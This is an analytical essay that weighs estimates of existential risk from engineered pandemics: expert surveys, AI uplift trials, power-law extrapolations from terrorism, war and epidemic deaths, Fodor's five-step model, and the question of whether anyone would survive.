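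A writer on the EA Forum who searched for surveys in 2026 thought only the one by Sabra and colleagues was designed well enough to support any conclusion, and that it showed only that biosecurity experts have some concern about engineered pathogens. The writer called for a large survey that does not select people for being worried already, and noted that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of work on these risks, had given more than $290 million for biosecurity. The writer's assessment seems right. Nobody has shown whether most experts are deeply skeptical of Ord's figure, so Thorstad can't appeal to experts and has to rely on his other reasons for doubt.

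### From an epidemic to an existential catastrophe

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one in every 80,000 people worldwide, so the 2025 study doesn't estimate existential risk. It can still show what else someone would have to believe to reach Ord's figure.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic of this size stays at 0.3 percent for 75 years. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.997^75, or about 20 percent. Any engineered pandemic that ended in existential catastrophe would presumably be among these epidemics. To get from 20 percent to Ord's 1 in 30, there would have to be about a one in six chance that, if such epidemics happen at all, one of them ends in existential catastrophe. If the yearly chance is 1.5 percent, the chance of at least one epidemic is about 68 percent, and the second step needs a probability of only about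 1 in 20. The same sum works for the tournament's estimates, which cover extinction alone:

| Estimate for the century | Second step needed at 0.3% a year | Second step needed at 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe: 1 in 30 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 20 |
| Tournament specialists, extinction: 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 70 |
| Superforecasters, extinction: 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 7,000 |

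One in six looks very high for a category that starts at 100,000 deaths. Covid-19 killed millions of people and never came close to ending civilisation. Someone defending Ord could reply that he expects most of the risk to come from the technology of later decades, so a forecast for 2028 shouldn't be extended unchanged to the end of the century, and that an attacker who wants everyone dead would not produce a typical epidemic. Both replies are reasonable, but the second step still depends on personal judgment, and none of the surveys included a direct question about it.

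### What AI has changed

Most of the evidence about AI bears only on the first step, the yearly chance of an epidemic. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review, found the research new and often speculative, and concluded from it that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, this raises the experts' forecast for 2028 from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent.

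*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models that score well on tests also help people in a laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

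Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27 percent of people would succeed with AI and 12 percent without it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. The result is good evidence that those models didn't help complete beginners very much more than having no AI, but it's compatible with a modest effect.

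The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters predicted the trial more accurately than specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also said that if a future trial found that AI made success five times as likely, the chance of an outbreak would about double. The superforecasters' greater accuracy gives some support to Thorstad's preference for the superforecasters in the earlier tournament. It is only one result, though, and predicting an eight-week trial is very different from predicting extinction by 2100.

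The trial's reassuring result may also be going out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that wrong advice from the AI explained part of the failure. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent on computer-based biology tasks, which don't require manual skill.

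### Practitioners and the laboratories' own assessments

People with long laboratory experience disagree about how much of this matters. The professionals Olvera interviewed think biological weapons are hard to make and also bad weapons, because nobody can aim them or control when they spread. AI may make some steps in producing them easier, but it also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so Olvera doesn't think it has yet changed which kind of attack someone would choose. This is a good argument about people who want to achieve something by violence, but it doesn't apply to the attackers Kaufman worries about, who would want the uncontrolled spread.

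Olvera also reports two experts' estimates of the number of Americans with the skills and access to misuse the genome of a virus. One estimated tens of thousands and the other fewer than a hundred. They disagreed mainly about how hard one technical step is and whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night. Ord's argument about the spread of biotechnology depends on how many capable people there are. Since two experts differ by a factor of a hundred or more about one country today, probably no one knows the number for the whole world in 2085.

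Her interviewees rely a good deal on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily get from a text. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on it, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. They and their co-authors claim about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, so both sides of this dispute include people who know laboratories. The trial gives some support to each side. Very few beginners finished, but more than half of those without AI succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge.

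Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at about 1 to 2 percent. He was not estimating the chance of extinction. He said the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had reached a similar figure. That roughly matches their estimate for a world with more capable AI, but their baseline estimate was 0.3 percent.

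Moulange expects AI to help people with some training more than novices, just as coding tools help programmers more than people who have never written code. He pointed to tests by the AI company Anthropic in which its Claude Opus 4.5 model brought people with doctoral-level training close to the company's danger threshold. Most of the experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were also more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. If they are right, a trial of beginners did not test the people who pose the greater risk.

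The AI companies have become more worried, but less sure what their tests mean. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. A few months later, Anthropic said it was not sure how the help it measured in tests of Claude Opus 4.6 would carry over to the real world. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, published by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. The cases fit Moulange's view that trained people are the ones to watch, but they can't show how often this happens or whether any of the scientists meant harm.

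None of these assessments gives a probability of extinction. Moulange came closest when he called mirror bacteria an "extinction-level concern" and said AI might make it possible to create them sooner than the ten or more years people usually expect. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that only a state program would be close enough to making them for AI to help much, and Moulange added the very top academic laboratories. Experiments with novices may therefore be least informative about the threats that could plausibly kill everyone.

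## Calculations that put the probability far lower

A few writers have tried to calculate the probability of extinction instead of asking people to estimate it. Most of their answers are far below Ord's 1 in 30, but they differ from one another by factors of millions, mainly because the writers counted different past events and extrapolated to different degrees beyond them.

### Low figures from supporters of the work

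In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that society should spend more on preventing extinction from biological weapons. They make three rough estimates of the risk, which Thorstad criticises in Part 12 of his series.

Their first estimate is the 2 percent from the 2008 survey, an informal poll at an Oxford conference. Like Lewis, they have little trust in that survey.

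The second calculation is based on the US government's report on gain-of-function research, which put the yearly chance that an accident in an American laboratory would start a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, then multiply by four because they assume that the United States does a quarter of the world's research of this kind. That gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. They then assume that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end in existential catastrophe, a number they admit is "somewhat arbitrary".

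The third uses power laws. Earlier studies of attacks with chemical and biological weapons suggested that the chance of an attack killing at least *N* people is about *N*^-0.5. The calculation for terrorism has three steps:

1. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^-0.5, or about 1.4 × 10^-5.
2. At one attack a year, this is also the yearly chance of such an attack.
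3. If 10 percent of attacks on that scale eventually lead to extinction, the yearly risk is 1.4 × 10^-6.

The exponent for war is 0.41, which means about 1 war in 10,000 is that deadly. If a new war starts every two years, biological weapons cause a tenth of the worst cases, and a tenth of those lead to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is about 5 × 10^-7.

| Approach | Chance per year | Chance per century | Compared with Ord's 1 in 30 |
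|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | not given | 1 in 50 (by 2100) | 0.6 times as high |
| Laboratory research | 1.6 × 10^-8 to 8 × 10^-7 | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 12,500 | 400 to 20,000 times lower |
| Power law for terrorism | 1.4 × 10^-6 | 1 in 7,000 | 240 times lower |
| Power law for war | 5 × 10^-7 | 1 in 20,000 | 670 times lower |

Even these figures may be too high. Thorstad doubts that 10,000 reruns of Covid-19 would produce one existential catastrophe, and the same doubt applies to the 1 in 10,000 figure in the laboratory estimate. The terrorism formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but of the 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 listed in the paper's own source, only the anthrax letters killed anyone. Assuming one deadly attack in about four decades, instead of one a year, would cut the result to around 1 in 300,000 per century. Changing the exponent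 from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut it by another factor of nine.

The paper also gives a strong reason to think its figures may be too low. Its models leave out what it describes as the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. Ord's estimate is mostly a forecast of that development. The power laws are therefore a reasonable guide to a century in which attackers stay much as they have been, but someone who expects the technology to change the risk greatly can accept them without lowering an estimate of 1 in 30 very much.

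Millett and Snyder-Beattie still favour work to reduce the risk because they count future generations. They assume that extinction would mean the loss of about 10^16 years of life, and that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk by 1 percent. They estimate that this would save a year of life for between $0.12 and $1,600. When they discount future lives by 1 to 5 percent a year, though, the cost under the laboratory and power-law estimates is between $110,000 and $16 million, which is worse than ordinary health care. Someone who accepts their lower estimates of the risk would therefore have to care a great deal about the distant future to prioritise this work over ordinary health care.

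### Grilo's extrapolation from terrorism

In a December 2023 EA Forum post, *Can a terrorist attack cause human extinction? Not on priors*, Vasco Grilo estimated the annual probability of extinction from a terrorist attack at about 4 × 10^-15. That is 1 in 2.5 trillion per century, about 80 billion times lower than Ord's estimate. Grilo took deaths from past terrorist attacks as a share of the world's population, used standard software to fit 111 types of probability distribution to these shares, and extended the curves to the point where everyone is dead.

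Aaron Clauset and colleagues' study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks of all kinds implies an exponent of about 1.4, compared with 0.5 for chemical and biological attacks. At 1.4, the chance that an attack kills 5 billion people drops from 1.4 × 10^-5 to about 3 × 10^-14. The larger set of attacks gives a more precise estimate of the exponent, but it is less relevant to pandemics because nearly all the attacks used bombs or guns, which stop killing when the attack is over, whereas a contagious pathogen goes on spreading.

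The exponent, which sets the slope, also drifted between roughly 0.75 and 1.75 over the fifty years that Clauset and colleagues studied. That drift alone changes the chance of 5 billion deaths by a factor of 5 billion.

### Why the far tail gives a lower answer

Grilo explains his approach more fully in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), a later study of war and other organised violence between 1400 and 2000. Under a power law, the chance that conflict kills at least a share *x* of humanity in a year is (*m*/*x*)^*a*, where *m* sets where the curve starts and *a* sets how steeply it falls. Extinction is *x* = 1. The curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so one can estimate the probability of extinction by fitting a line to the data and reading its value at *x* = 1.

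The real data don't fall on a straight line, because years with higher death tolls become rarer much faster once deaths pass about 0.1 percent of the world's population. A line drawn through all the moderately bad years is shallow and gives a fairly high probability of extinction, while the steeper line through only the very worst years gives a lower one.

The estimate depends heavily on *a*. In round numbers, conflict killed at least 0.4 percent of humanity in about 5 percent of the years, and extinction would kill 250 times that share. If *a* is 1, the yearly chance of extinction is 0.05/250, or 1 in 5,000. If *a* is 4, it is 0.05/250^4, or about 1 in 80 billion.

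Grilo's own results have the same spread. When he used roughly the worst half of the years, he got about 0.012 percent a year, close to an earlier estimate by Stephen Clare, another writer on the Forum. When he used only the 32 worst years, he got 9 × 10^-12, more than ten million times lower. He prefers the lower estimate because extinction lies at the far end of the curve, where the worst years should be the best guide.

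That is sensible, but the 32 years are not independent pieces of evidence. The deadliest came in the first half of the seventeenth century, largely because of the Thirty Years' War, and they rank highest only after Grilo's correction for missing records. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, supplied the guesses behind that correction and called them "not much better than a wild-assed guess".

### The same method applied to epidemics

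A month later Grilo used deaths from epidemics since 1500, which are much closer to the subject, and did not get an astronomically low answer. In *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* (2024), he reports these yearly probabilities:

| Years included in the fit | Chance of extinction per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of at least 0.2 percent of humanity | 0.021 percent | 2 percent |
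| At least 1.3 percent | 0.082 percent | 8 percent |
| At least 7.3 percent | 9.8 × 10^-7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The two worst years only | 1.5 × 10^-34 | effectively zero |

The first two rows fall on either side of Ord's 3.3 percent. Grilo thought the worst years should count most, but accepted that two data points were far too few to justify the last row. He concluded that a pandemic could "possibly" cause extinction, at least on priors.

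This is poor support for Ord, though. The data cover natural epidemics, and humanity could hardly have survived 2,000 centuries at a 2 percent risk of extinction in each. The worst years are from the sixteenth century, when diseases from Europe, Asia and Africa reached the Americas. One commenter pointed out that no large population is so isolated today, so the data probably overstate natural risk. Another had found that a power law with a cut-off, which falls faster at the extreme end, fitted the same data well and made the worst outcomes much less likely. Grilo himself guessed that the yearly risk of extinction from a natural pandemic was below 10^-10, far lower than his curves implied.

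The first commenter also noted that human-made pandemics, which are a larger worry, don't appear in the record. The exercise is most useful as a check on the terrorism figure. When the same author applied much the same reasoning to a different set of deaths, the estimate rose from one in trillions to several percent, so the choice of data accounts for most of the result.

### How much confidence a curve deserves

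The most serious problem for Grilo's smallest numbers is model uncertainty, the chance that the model behind a probability is wrong. Several readers raised this problem.

Suppose someone gives 99 percent weight to Grilo's terrorism model and 1 percent to a rival model in which the risk is 10^-6 a year. The combined estimate is

0.99 × (4 × 10^-15) + 0.01 × 10^-6 ≈ 10^-8 a year.

The rival curve accounts for nearly all of the combined estimate, which is 2.5 million times higher than Grilo's figure. The rival would dominate unless its weight were below about 4 in a billion, and very few people could justify that much confidence in their choice of curve.

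A commenter called Linch raised a similar objection to Grilo in a discussion of war. Linch thought history might justify a prior of one in a million a year, or perhaps one in a billion, but not one much lower. Linch reasoned that only about 4 billion species have ever existed, so even if we were nearly certain that conflict had never wiped one out, the prior would not fall much below one in a billion. Grilo replied that this was too agnostic, because the same reasoning would stop anyone from putting the chance that a person born in 2024 grows taller than the distance to the Sun much below one in a million.

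Linch replied that the limits on height come from bones, food and air, and that a fitted curve is much weaker evidence. If male height averages about 172 centimetres with a standard deviation of 8, a normal curve makes a man of 242 centimetres roughly a one in 10^18 event. Linch wouldn't have relied on that curve to rule out such a man, and another commenter noted that several people born since 1980 have been taller. Grilo answered that he would have avoided this mistake because he would have looked at the tallest people on record instead of fitting a curve to everyone. That is a fair defence of his method, but nobody knows of a comparable physical limit on deaths from terrorism, apart from the size of the population.

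His more general answer is that a model's weight should depend on how plausible its predictions are. He thinks a model that predicts a high risk of extinction should get little weight because it conflicts with the low prior set by history. This is right in principle, but the rival model in the example doesn't noticeably conflict with history. If the yearly risk were 10^-6, the chance of a century without extinction would be 99.99 percent, and under Grilo's model it is practically 100 percent, so surviving a century hardly favours either model. Smaller attacks could help to choose between them, but only if large and small attacks come from the same kind of people using the same kind of means. Kaufman denies this, arguing that some attackers have no use for a small attack.

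The estimate also depends on how the curves are combined. In the conflict study, the median yearly risk across all the distributions was zero, and the mean was 0.6 percent. The mean looks much too high, because a constant yearly risk of 0.6 percent would have given humanity less than a 3 percent chance of lasting from 1400 to 2000. Zero can't be right either. Clare and a fellow commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, favoured some kind of average, while Grilo preferred the median because a single curve with an extreme result can raise the mean by many orders of magnitude.

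Clare objected more bluntly in the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction?* He accepted that his own estimate had been too high but said that Grilo's figure for war, about 1 in 15 trillion a year, was so small that "something must be going wrong". Grilo replied that the figure was neither his best guess nor a preliminary version of it. The same presumably goes for his terrorism figure, and anyone who quotes 4 × 10^-15 as Grilo's estimate of the danger from engineered pandemics is misusing it.

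Model uncertainty supports middling estimates much more than high ones. In the example, an annual risk of 10^-8 is still only one in a million per century. A model with 1 percent weight cannot raise the total to Ord's 1 in 30, because even if extinction were certain under that model, it would add only 1 percentage point. Reaching Ord's figure this way requires giving a high-risk model substantial weight and justifying that weight.

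### Traffic deaths and asteroids

Another commenter asked whether Grilo's approach would also "show" that AI is harmless, since AI is a machine and machines such as cars and factory equipment kill a tiny share of humanity each year. Grilo agreed that this argument would be a mistake. He thought past wars were a much better guide to future wars than road accidents are to AI, and that past extinctions of species were a better comparison for AI.

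He is probably right about war, but his answer makes the terrorism figure harder to defend for engineered pandemics. If AI belongs in a different category from cars, a contagious weapon arguably belongs in a different category from truck bombs. The most important difference here is that a pathogen copies itself from person to person.

Greenblatt raised a similar problem with asteroids. Judging by two centuries of deaths from impacts, a billion deaths would look almost impossible. Grilo replied that the worst year of war in his data had killed about 0.3 percent of humanity, only a few hundred times short of extinction, whereas asteroid deaths were at least ten million times short. By that test, terrorism is much closer to asteroids than to war, because the September 11 attacks killed about one in two million people worldwide.

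### Fodor's five steps

James Fodor took a different route in a critical review of *The Precipice* on the EA Forum. He divided extinction by an engineered pandemic into five steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had already happened:

1. A pathogen capable of causing extinction is possible at all: 1 percent.
2. People become able to make it within the next century: 10 percent.
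3. Someone makes and releases it: 20 percent.
4. Public health measures fail in every major country: 10 percent.
5. Medicine fails to produce an answer in time: 10 percent.

The product is 2 × 10^-6, or 1 in 500,000. That is about 17,000 times lower than Ord's figure, 50 times lower than the superforecasters' median, and the same as the 0.0002 percent estimate that 80,000 Hours lists. Fodor said that nobody should take the numbers very seriously. He wanted to show how far he disagreed with Ord and why. He thought his method was at least more transparent than Ord's, which gives readers nothing to check.

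This calculation is more transparent, so it is easy to see how little it takes to change the answer. If the five steps have probabilities of 30, 50, 30, 50 and 50 percent, which are only illustrative but not outlandish, the product is about 1 percent. The probabilities of the last two steps are especially easy to set too low, because by then someone has already made a pathogen capable of causing extinction, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect its maker to have designed it to defeat medical countermeasures.

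A commenter with a background in biosecurity agreed that causing extinction directly with a pandemic would be extremely hard at present, and said most people in the field who would give an opinion thought so too. But the commenter found Fodor's first step "oddly strong", because a pathogen capable of this could be physically possible even though evolution has not produced one. The commenter considered Fodor's claim that hardly anyone would want such a weapon his weakest argument, because states have built biological weapons meant to spread widely and kill civilians in large numbers. The commenter also warned that some specialists would disagree with Fodor but not tell him why, because of information hazards.

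The scientists' later warning about mirror bacteria makes the 1 percent in the first step harder to defend. They didn't claim that such bacteria would kill everyone, but it is difficult to be 99 percent sure that no extinction-level pathogen is possible when experienced biologists say they can't rule out something close to one.

Another commenter pointed out that Fodor had estimated the probability of extinction and Ord the probability of existential catastrophe, but didn't think this explained much of the gap between their estimates, because Ord is fairly optimistic about recovery from a collapse.

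### From billions dead to no survivors

All of these calculations depend on some view of how a pandemic that kills billions could go on to kill everyone else. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume a 10 percent chance of extinction once an attack has killed more than 5 billion people. Today, 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive.

Fodor took 7,000 people as the smallest population that could survive in the long run. To get below that, a pandemic would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of humanity, directly or through its consequences. The worst loss that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite is 98 percent, among the Western Abenaki of North America after European diseases arrived. The same loss worldwide would leave around 160 million people, and the survivors would have to suffer it two or three more times to fall to 7,000. Fodor doubted that famine or war would kill the rest,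 since survivors would have more stored food per person and weakened states would find it harder to fight. One major country that kept the disease out would also be enough to prevent extinction.

Isolated groups make total extinction less likely still. Suppose there are 50 such groups, each large enough to sustain itself and each with only a 10 percent chance of escaping infection. If their chances are independent, the probability that none escapes is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. But they may not be independent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the pathogen reaches every group through shared supplies or deliberate spread, the probability that none escapes is over 10 percent. The existence of many islands and remote villages is therefore reassuring only to the extent that their chances of infection are independent.

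The crews of refuges such as submarines and Antarctic stations could also wait out an outbreak, but they would eventually have to come back for food, and few crews could found a lasting population on their own.

The survivors argument is the best reason to think that extinction is much less likely than a death toll in the billions, but it is a weaker argument against permanent collapse. Fodor notes that civilisation in Mesoamerica survived population losses of up to 90 percent in the sixteenth century, as Europe's had survived the Black Death. In both cases large societies survived elsewhere, but none would remain after a worldwide collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, observes that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened. The same is true of a worldwide collapse. If a pandemic had a 1 percent chance of causing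 civilisation to collapse everywhere, and the survivors had a 5 percent chance of never rebuilding it, the existential risk from that path alone would be 1 in 2,000. That is 250 times Fodor's figure for extinction, but still well below Ord's estimate.
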